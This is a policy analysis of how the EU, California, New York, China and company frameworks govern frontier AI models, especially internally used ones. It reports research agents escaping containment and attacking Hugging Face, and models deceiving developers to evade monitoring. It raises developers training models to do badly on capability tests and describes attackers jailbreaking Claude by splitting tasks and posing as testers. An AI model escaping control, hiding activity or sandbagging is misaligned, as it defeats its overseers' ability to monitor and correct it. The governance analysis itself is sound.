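A one-time assessment of an internal model can go out of date. No customer depends on a stable version, so the company can change the model whenever it likes. Suppose an assistant assessed in January can only read the company's code. In February its developers let it edit the code, and in March they let it start training runs. Each change may look minor, but together they make the system very different from the one assessed in January.

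The EU's Code of Practice best handles models that change after an assessment, because it ties reassessment to changes such as new tools or more computing power for the model's answers. But the provider decides whether a change "materially" undermines its earlier safety case, so a series of small changes may never trigger a new one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also let the developer decide when it has modified a model enough to require new disclosures. The federal bill would rely mainly on an assessment before release, and an internal model may never be released.

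Regular reports help only if they are frequent enough. Kwon and Casper describe California's summaries on internal use as quarterly, but the law allows "another written schedule", according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Even three months may be too long, since the agents at OpenAI were inside Hugging Face's systems 60 days after one of them left the first known message on 12 May.

A regulator may not know that an internal model exists. The regulator needs facts such as the training compute to find out whether a law covers the model, but it may have no power to demand them until it can show that the law applies. New York's register will list the large companies that develop frontier models, but not the models they use internally or what those models can do.

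When companies do report, regulators have little means of checking what they say. California and New York ask for summaries of risk assessments rather than the test results behind them. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a provider must give the AI Office a detailed report when it places a model on the market. For an internal model, the office mostly sees the provider's general safety framework. The Code also requires reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life, but only for models that the AI Act covers.

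### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal models

Internal use of a model is easier to regulate if the provider later releases it. *Generally Speaking* (Arnold & Porter, 2025) explains that the duties for general-purpose models apply throughout a model's life, which the Commission counts from the large pre-training run. The Code of Practice also requires signatories to assess systemic risk before a model reaches the market. But while a model is still internal, outsiders cannot tell whether the provider intends to release it.

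Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company never releases. Article 2 covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The Next Web therefore doubts that the duty to report serious incidents applied to OpenAI's research model.

Pistillo considers whether internal use could count as placing a model on the market. The Act defines this as making the model available on the EU market for the first time, which includes supplying it for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. Another EU law, on products linked to deforestation, applies a similar phrase to use in a trader's own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. But few people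 would describe a model used only inside the company that developed it as being on the market. Pistillo concedes that counting internal use would also erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

He finds a less direct argument more persuasive. Under the EU AI Act, putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An agent counts as a system because its model works through tools, permissions and an interface. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The Act would therefore apply to a developer's model if the developer gave its engineers in Paris a coding agent built on it.

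A recital such as Recital 97 can help to interpret an article but can't override it. Pistillo uses this principle to dismiss another recital, which seems to widen the exemption for research. His opponents can apply the same principle to Recital 97, because Article 2 doesn't mention putting models into service. He can answer that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means.

The recital's exception for internal use covers only "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's travel receipts would probably qualify, but one that helps build the company's next commercial model may not. The recital also keeps models with systemic risk under their obligations, so the exception probably doesn't apply to the most capable models.

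It is unclear what "in the Union" in the EU AI Act means for a model on an American server. Pistillo argues that the Act could apply if staff in Europe use the system, or even if they only use its output. A company could try to avoid the Act by keeping the system and its output away from its European offices.

The research exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act covers models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately, although a company could claim that all its internal AI research is scientific. To distinguish the two, Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, the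 exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that helps make the next product more capable.

Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has problems. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous, yet it is pure science. EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A basic research discovery may end up in a commercial model a year later.

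Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act separately exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this as covering only work done before a model is deployed at all, even internally. On that reading, whether the exemption applies depends on when testing ends and use begins, which the Act does not define.

He also points to an odd result of the narrow reading, under which the Act could apply to an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not to one built on the company's most powerful model. That is a good reason to amend the law, but it does not prove that the current text covers both systems.

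Pistillo calls the question open, although his conclusion describes the rule for AI systems as "clear-cut". Kwon and Casper also favour coverage, but they rely on an earlier version of his analysis, so their agreement adds little. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) applies the question to the Hugging Face attack and warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it out of scope. The argument from Recital 97 is strongest for a model its developer uses for daily work, and much weaker for a prototype under test.

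### The law that applied to OpenAI's research model

OpenAI's research model was somewhere between being tested and being in service. A few employees were using it for research, which suggests that it was already in service, but it attacked Hugging Face during a test. The exemption for scientific research seems to fit poorly, because training a model to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents is close to product development. The exemption for testing before deployment is a better defence. OpenAI could also argue that nobody used the model in the EU.

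The research model may also have come from the same pre-training run as a released model, although their similar size doesn't show that it did. If so, the Commission might treat both as stages in the life of one model, with duties that had already begun. Even if the Act applied, the AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August, three weeks after the attack.

SB 53 applied if training the research model took more than 10^26 operations, but OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't show whether it did. If the model was above the threshold, OpenAI's published framework had to address the risks of using it internally, and the company had to send summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. Whether OpenAI also had to review those assessments before using the model depends on what counts as using it "extensively". A handful of users might not count, but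 METR counted about 1,200 agents. SB 53 also lets the developer decide how securely to isolate a model during tests.

None of the other frontier laws applied. The RAISE Act was not yet in force, the governor of Illinois had signed that state's law only days earlier, and the federal bill had not become law. China's Interim Measures exclude models that a company doesn't offer to the public.

General law still applied, but mostly after the fact. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that 15 states have told it to preserve documents. Laws against hacking usually require intent, which is hard to prove when no employee told the agents to attack anyone.

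Federal policy may have changed since. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a new Trump administration framework as a de facto licensing system for AI models. As of mid-October, the administration had not published the framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

### Remedies and their costs

Kwon and Casper suggest building on California's confidential summaries. Developers could also submit the test results and methods behind their assessments, so that officials could check the conclusions. The state would need secure storage and staff who understand the material, and a leak could give competitors or foreign governments valuable secrets. Reports contain only what a company's managers know. If OpenAI had submitted one at the end of June, it might well have left out the message board, because the managers who handled the July outage did not yet know how important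 it was.

A law could instead impose duties when a model shows a dangerous capability, such as sophisticated deception or the ability to work without supervision. This would catch changes between reports, but regulators would have to keep the list of capabilities up to date, and a company could train its models to do badly on the relevant tests. Testing can also be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed, and in that case a duty that started only after the results were in would have come too late.

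Basing a company's duties on the conditions in which a model runs would be safer. Kwon and Casper propose asking whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The research model would have met the last condition before the test began. But many harmless experiments would also meet it, and regulators would depend on companies to report the conditions honestly. A limit on the total computing power that a model uses while running is easier to verify, though it is a weaker measure of the danger.

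Kwon and Casper add that internal models could meet the safety requirements that developers already follow for public ones. That would suit an assistant that engineers use every day, but it would work badly for tests like OpenAI's, because evaluators sometimes have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. For those tests, the law would have to require stronger isolation instead.

Inspectors could check what companies report by visiting them to examine the records that developers would keep of changes, tests and incidents. The American nuclear regulator already keeps inspectors at power plants, and drug companies submit trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing on people. Inspecting AI companies would take rare skills and a lot of time. METR and Redwood Research needed 91 pages to analyse a single week at OpenAI, even though they already knew that something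 had gone wrong.

Penalties would help enforce these duties. Kwon and Casper mention fines based on revenue, personal liability for executives who mislead regulators, and a ban on releasing new models until the company's internal use complies with the law. These penalties work only if someone discovers the violation, and employees are often the only people who can. At OpenAI, a team had seen agents reaching the internet about six weeks before the attack. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report concerns. New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState.

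## What covered developers must do, and who checks

The EU AI Act requires more from developers of the most capable models than California or New York does, and the European Commission can impose much larger fines. But in all three places, developers run most of the safety tests themselves and decide how much risk to accept. China prescribes tests and pass marks, but mainly for the text and images produced by AI services offered to the public. By early December 2026, four months after gaining its enforcement powers, the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies but had not announced a fine or formal proceedings against any of them.

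### What every provider in the EU must document

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets duties on documentation, copyright and training summaries for providers of general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source releases. These duties require providers to produce information but don't limit what a model can do.

The training summary is the only one of these documents that a provider has to publish. The Commission's template requires the provider to name the large public datasets it used. For material collected from the web, the provider must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content supplied. A newspaper can learn from this list whether the provider copied heavily from its website, but not which articles.

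The Code of Practice's chapters on transparency and copyright turn these duties into routine steps. A signatory fills in a standard form for each model and keeps it for ten years. The web crawlers it uses to collect training data must obey robots.txt, a file in which website owners state what crawlers may not copy, and must not bypass paywalls. The signatory must also give copyright holders somewhere to send complaints. The European Commission explains that the third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few providers whose models have systemic risk.

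### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires these few providers to evaluate their models, including with adversarial tests that try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The article, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use, which could matter a great deal when something goes wrong during testing.

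The Code's safety chapter explains how to assess a systemic risk, which the Act doesn't do. Signatories must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. The Commission's list, quoted in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), adds threats to fundamental rights. Under the Code, a signatory must look for those threats and for other risks to health, safety and society, but it decides for itself whether any of them is systemic. If a signatory concludes that biased answers about job applicants aren't a systemic risk, the chapter doesn't require it to test for them.

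Each signatory decides what level of each systemic risk is unacceptable. The Code requires it to define measurable risk tiers, usually based on what a model can do, justify them, and include a safety margin. Suppose one signatory's limit for cyberattacks is a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. In tests, its new model completes six of the ten steps in such an attack, so the signatory releases it. A more cautious signatory might have set the limit at five steps and not released the same model. Both could comply with the Code. The AI Office can read their reasoning and object to it, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a numerical limit that would settle the disagreement.

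The provider's own staff also do most of the testing. Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter must bring in independent external evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Only signatories accept this duty. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluations, but the Act's preamble allows them to be internal or external. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts, which overstates the requirement.

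The AI Office doesn't have to approve a signatory's report on a model before the model goes on the market, so it may find a mistake in the provider's assessment only after customers have started using the model.

### What happens to a company that does not sign

Companies that sign and follow the Code may rely on it to show that they meet their duties under the Act, but the Commission can still find that they fall short. A round-up on Mondaq is therefore wrong to claim that these companies "will be deemed to comply". Companies that don't sign have the same duties but give up this easier way to show compliance.

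Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that under the Commission's guidelines, developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, can expect more information requests and will have to answer them in more detail. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so staying out carries somewhat more legal risk.

It also gives a company more freedom in its methods. Meta doesn't have to use the Code's tiers, its rules on external evaluators or its deadlines for reporting incidents. The AI Office would have to argue from the general wording of Article 55 that Meta's alternatives were too weak.

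### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it identifies and responds to dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators, and protects its models' parameters from theft. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessment.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The law specifies which disasters developers must consider, but not how likely a disaster may be before they must hold a model back. Under SB 53, a developer can set a lenient threshold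 as long as it publishes the threshold and sticks to it.

The attorney general can, however, seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its own framework, fails to publish a required document or doesn't report an incident. A developer can change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties may tempt developers to promise less, since vague commitments are harder to violate.

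SB 53 requires developers to state whether and how outsiders took part in their assessments, but it doesn't require an audit. An earlier version of the bill would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

Employees are the other possible check. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates on the company's response. An engineer in another department who notices escaped agents may have to rely instead on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

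New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach from January 2027. It gives developers much less time to report incidents than California does and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also followed the general model. All three states require developers to manage catastrophic risk but largely let them decide what level of risk is tolerable.

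### China's tests and pass marks

Chinese regulators leave less to the company's discretion. Providers use the Basic Security Requirements of 2024 to assess the security of influential services offered to the public. A national standard that builds on those requirements took effect in November 2025.

The 31 risks in the requirements fall into five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", nine discrimination, five commercial misconduct, seven the rights of other people, and two inaccurate or unreliable answers from services that need to be dependable. The document sets figures for testing them:

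| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

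The last row addresses a weakness of safety tests that reward refusal. A provider can't pass by making its model refuse every question about Chinese history or politics, because the model must also answer the harmless ones.

The provider may run the assessment itself or hire someone else, so China also relies on the company's work. But the standard sets the pass marks, and a model that gives acceptable answers to only 85% of the questions fails regardless of the developer's opinion.

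These precise pass marks cover a narrow set of dangers. The requirements include advice to providers to watch for longer-term risks, such as models that copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but no tests for them. A model could meet every pass mark in the table and still be able to break into another company's network. Some of the pass marks also measure censorship, because the standard counts politically forbidden content as a safety risk.

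### The White House Accord

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

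The accord calls for an external auditor, which SB 53 doesn't require, and Meta signed it despite not having signed the EU's Code. But the accord is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding". If an auditor reports that a company ignores its own controls, the company may face embarrassment and perhaps pressure from the White House, but the accord doesn't give anyone the power to fine it.

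### One break-in under four systems

To see the differences, suppose that on a Monday in February 2027 a large AI developer discovers that a model it is testing broke into another company's servers over the weekend. The model copied some private code and caused a few million dollars of damage. Nobody was hurt, and the developer never planned to release the model.

| System | Must the developer report it? | To whom? | Deadline | Maximum fine for silence |
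|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, signatory of the safety chapter | Yes, if the Act covers the model | AI Office | 5 days | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, non-signatory | Open to dispute, even if the Act covers the model | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | The same |
| California | Probably only if the model also deceived its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million |
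| New York | Much as in California | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat |
| China | Not under the rules on generative AI | None under those rules | None under those rules | None under those rules |
| White House Accord | No legal duty | No authority with legal powers | None | None |

**The EU.** A signatory has five days to report the break-in because the Code treats it as a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline would be two days if the model had seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, ten if someone had died, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The signatory must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission can fine companies only for violating the Act, not the Code, but a signatory that misses the five-day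 deadline will find it hard to claim that it reported without undue delay.

A non-signatory could more easily defend a decision not to report. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Copied code may not count as any of these, so the developer could stay silent and, if the Commission found out, claim that it had nothing to report.

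Either developer could also argue that the Act doesn't cover a model that is still being tested. After the real incidents of summer 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported lawyers' view that the research exemption excludes testing from the Act. The Commission seems to be considering a way around this. People cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55's reference to "development" supports that argument, but the argument works only if the provider already has duties for that model.

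California's definition of a critical safety incident depends mostly on physical harm. It covers theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model if someone is killed or injured, and it covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A break-in that costs a few million dollars but injures no one falls far short of this definition.

The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception reveals a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer in the example might have to report on that ground if the model hid its activity. But deception doesn't count when it occurs in an evaluation designed to produce it, so the developer would have to work out whether its test was designed to do that. If the model poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within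 24 hours.

SB 53's reporting duty applies to every frontier developer, but its fines apply only to large ones. A new laboratory with little revenue could therefore ignore the 15-day deadline without facing a penalty under SB 53. For a large developer, the fine is small. A developer with annual revenue of $10 billion would face a maximum fine of $1 million in California, or 0.01% of its revenue, compared with $300 million in the EU. Much the same incidents count under New York's law, but developers have three days to report them instead of 15.

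**China.** The Interim Measures don't apply to this unreleased model. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents set a shorter deadline. Since November 2025, ordinary network operators have had to report significant incidents to the provincial cyberspace authority within four hours. But this duty falls mainly on the operator of the damaged network. If that operator doesn't know that an AI model was responsible, the authorities won't learn it from the report.

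All these deadlines depend on the developer noticing what its model did. The Code's five-day deadline starts when a signatory becomes aware of the model's involvement. In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and those days wouldn't have counted toward the deadline.

Officials said in a report on Euronext that OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission about their incidents that summer before the public knew. Virkkunen confirmed in November that the companies had filed reports, but ECO quotes her as saying that the Commission learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't solve that problem.

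### What the Commission can do

Christoph describes how the Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models increase in steps. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider must give access to the model, including its source code if necessary. Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to comply or to reduce a risk, and as a last resort to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

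Before issuing such an order, the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This avoids years of litigation, but the outcome depends on how specific the promises are. The Commission can easily check a promise to have two outside teams test every new model, but would struggle to check a promise to "strengthen the safety culture".

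The Commission can fine a provider for intentional or negligent violations. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that withhold information or refuse access, but according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the 3% maximum applies to those violations too.

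The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice" and formal powers as a tool for when those fail. This makes sense while few people outside the companies understand the models, because providers will disclose more in meetings with their engineers than in letters from their lawyers. But it also means that outsiders can't tell whether a provider has fixed a problem or the AI Office has let it pass.

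The Commission has also opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool, and a channel for downstream providers to report the developers whose models they use, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Downstream providers may be reluctant to use that channel, since a small firm that reports its only supplier risks the relationship its product depends on.

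### What the Commission has done so far

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

The Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluations, and how they monitor a model after release. It sent separate questions to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, requiring them to supply the summary and explain how they comply with copyright law.

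The second set shows that even a dull duty can be useful. Anyone can see whether a training summary exists, so the AI Office could identify the companies that hadn't published one without inspecting any models. It has no equally simple way to find a company whose cyberattack tests were too easy.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic then led the AI Office to question both companies more closely. Both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites. Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel met that day to discuss loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves, according to the European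 Commission.

ECO reports that on 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they occurred, and which models had behaved unexpectedly. According to Uuk, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If that is true, developers may become less able to answer accurately just as the Commission begins to depend on their answers.

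On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings would force the Commission to state which duty it believes applied to a model under test, though they wouldn't mean that either company had broken the law. OpenAI's attack came before the Commission could enforce the Act, but a false or incomplete answer to the Commission's questions now would be a new violation, which the Commission could punish without settling the older dispute.

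The EU's Digital Services Act gives some idea of how long enforcement may take. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the law's first duties taking effect, but imposed no fines in the first year. X's first fine, €120 million, came in December 2025, two years after the proceedings began. AI developers may release several generations of models in that time. The proceedings may still have been worthwhile, since Christoph argues that other platforms took their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. Politics could slow the AI cases further, because Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

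### Who does the checking

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Uuk's July figure for the whole office is slightly lower, at more than 125, but both figures are minimums.

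The total overstates the office's capacity to supervise dangerous models because the office also promotes AI research and industry. The safety unit's staff of about 40 is a better measure. The unit can draw on the EU's cybersecurity agency and the scientific panel, though most of the panel's members have other jobs in universities. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

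Christoph also warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models. The AI Office and the companies have to compete for them. An evaluator who gets most of her income from developers may hesitate to help the Commission build a case against one of them, even if nobody asks her to hold back.

By comparison, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff in 2025. It tests frontier models, generally with developers' voluntary cooperation, and can't issue fines. The EU has stronger powers but fewer specialists than Britain has for testing alone.

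California has split the work between two bodies that weren't set up to examine AI. The Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives the incident reports and the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. The attorney general decides whether to sue. From 2027, the emergency office must publish an annual, anonymised summary of the incidents reported to it. If developers report almost nothing, the public won't be able to tell whether their models behaved well or the definition of an incident was too narrow.

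### The dispute over self-declaration

In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the leaders of the EU's member states in the European Council. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. In Uuk's summary, the signatories call on the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. They object that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

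A provider tells the Commission how much compute it used, decides which further risks are systemic, sets its own limit for each risk, runs most of the tests and reports its own incidents. If it reports that its model can't carry out a complex cyberattack, it may be honestly mistaken because its testers gave the model too little time or too few tools, and the AI Office could read the whole report without noticing the mistake.

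The problem is less the law than how the Commission has used it so far. Article 92 already lets the Commission test a model itself, and the Code provides for external evaluators. The letter's claim that AI systems attacked European IT systems also goes beyond the public evidence, since the Commission was still asking that month which incidents had affected Europe.

The Commission's earlier statements suggest it would defend its approach by saying that it prefers to begin with technical discussions. Virkkunen has also pointed to the AI Office's technical staff and its power since August to compel access to models. Model evaluations are expensive, so it is reasonable to first ask a provider for the tests it has already run. That defence will weaken if the replies are inadequate and the Commission still doesn't test any models.

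Leading AI companies have proposed industry-led safety standards instead. They were pushing for these in September, two months before the letter, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Their engineers know best which tests reveal something useful, and a shared standard would prevent each company from choosing its own. But under Article 55, a provider that meets an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act. If developers wrote that standard, they would influence both the test and the pass mark, and the AI Office would have to prove that a company that met it was still breaking the law.

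## What company policies add, and how far they bind

Company policies can restrain a developer where the law requires little, but the developer usually decides whether a rule applies, whether to enforce it and how long to keep it. In September 2026, OpenAI held back part of what its most capable model could do because of a rule it had written. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had removed its best-known safety promise from its policy.

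### How an acceptable use policy works

An acceptable use policy binds customers through the developer's terms of service or the licence for its model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compares the policies of 30 developers. All 30 forbid illegal content, but only seven specifically mention weapons.

The developer then has to find out who is breaking the rules. Programs called classifiers scan prompts and answers for signs of misuse, such as malware or fraud, and staff may look at the suspicious ones. The developer can warn the customer, limit the number of requests or close the account. Many developers also train their models to refuse forbidden requests, which prevents some misuse.

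*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one serious case. A group that the company believes worked for the Chinese state used Anthropic's model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The attackers divided the work into small, harmless-looking tasks and told the model it was helping a security firm test its defences. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, closed the accounts it found over the next ten days and notified the victims. By then the group had broken into a few of its targets.

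Closing accounts also works poorly against people who can easily open new ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude and train their own models on its answers. Anthropic was protecting its business as well as the public. In Klyman's study, 16 of the 30 policies forbid customers to build a competing service.

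OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. Reports like these show that developers enforce their policies at least sometimes. But they cover only the cases that a developer caught and chose to publish, so outsiders can't tell how many violations it missed or how many customers it banned by mistake.

Stricter enforcement has drawbacks too. A developer can only detect misuse by monitoring what its customers write, which puts their privacy at risk. It may also ban researchers who try to make a model misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers fully exempted such researchers from its policy.

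He also argues that these policies shift responsibility to people who can't always bear it. It is reasonable to hold a customer responsible for spreading material that encourages self-harm, but much less so when the customer is thinking of harming himself and has asked the model for help.

### Why enforcement fails for downloaded models

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer, the developer can't see the prompts or answers, has no account to suspend, and can't take back the copy. It can restrict how that person uses the model only through the licence.

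When Klyman wrote, more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used the licence for Meta's Llama 2, far more than Meta could realistically monitor. Even if a developer learned that someone had broken its licence, suing would be difficult, because these licences rely on copyright and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's parameters. A developer may also be unable to sue someone who got the model from another user.

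The licence still influences companies, because their lawyers will usually advise them to obey it, but it does little to deter a fraudster working alone. Klyman found that developers of open-weight models forbid slightly more uses on average than other developers, and suggests this may be partly because developers give up little by adding a ban that nobody can enforce.

Enforcement is easier when a cloud company runs an open-weight model for its customers, because it can monitor requests and close accounts. But the cloud company has its own policy, and it may offer models from several developers whose policies differ. Klyman found little evidence that cloud companies enforce each developer's rules.

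### How a frontier safety framework works

Under a frontier safety framework, a developer describes a dangerous capability, tests whether its model has it, lists the safeguards such a model needs, and decides whether to go ahead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic's tests suggest a new model can do this, the company uses classifiers to block dangerous answers, controls who may bypass them, rewards people who find ways around them, and takes security measures against theft of the model.

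Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" decide whether these safeguards are enough. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard the company's public mission, must also approve.

Such a framework can be useful inside a company, because it makes staff discuss a danger before a release date is at stake. It is less useful to outsiders if they can't tell what would count as breaking it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that none of the 12 frameworks they studied clearly defined how much risk the developer would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, and phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

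### What five developers promise

The table compares four published frameworks and includes a Chinese developer that has not published one. It draws on Stelling and colleagues' study, the companies' documents and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. OpenAI's entry is based on its April 2025 framework.

| Developer | Main risks named | Main promise | Main weakness |
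|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Keep or improve current safeguards; publish a risk report every 3–6 months | Promises to delay a model only in situations that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level | Leadership can overrule the internal safety group |
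| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI | Review a model's safeguards once it reaches a critical capability | Unclear who can stop a release against the executives' wishes |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control | Work out how each catastrophe could happen and reduce the risk | No mechanism for auditing the framework |
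| Z.ai | None | No published framework | Relies on government rules |

All four frameworks concentrate on catastrophes. They overlap on biological weapons but differ on much else. Anthropic's policy, for instance, has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Most of the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues studied don't explain why they leave a risk out. Cohere, an exception, says it excludes AI systems that copy themselves, among other dangers, because it considers the research on them immature. None of the 12 has a proper process for discovering kinds of risk not yet on its list.

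At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, promised to publish a framework, but it had not done so by mid-2026. Alibaba and DeepSeek made no such promise and have no framework either. The Future of Life Institute attributes their safety ratings largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own actions. But the Chinese standard has no tests for whether a model helps with biological weapons.

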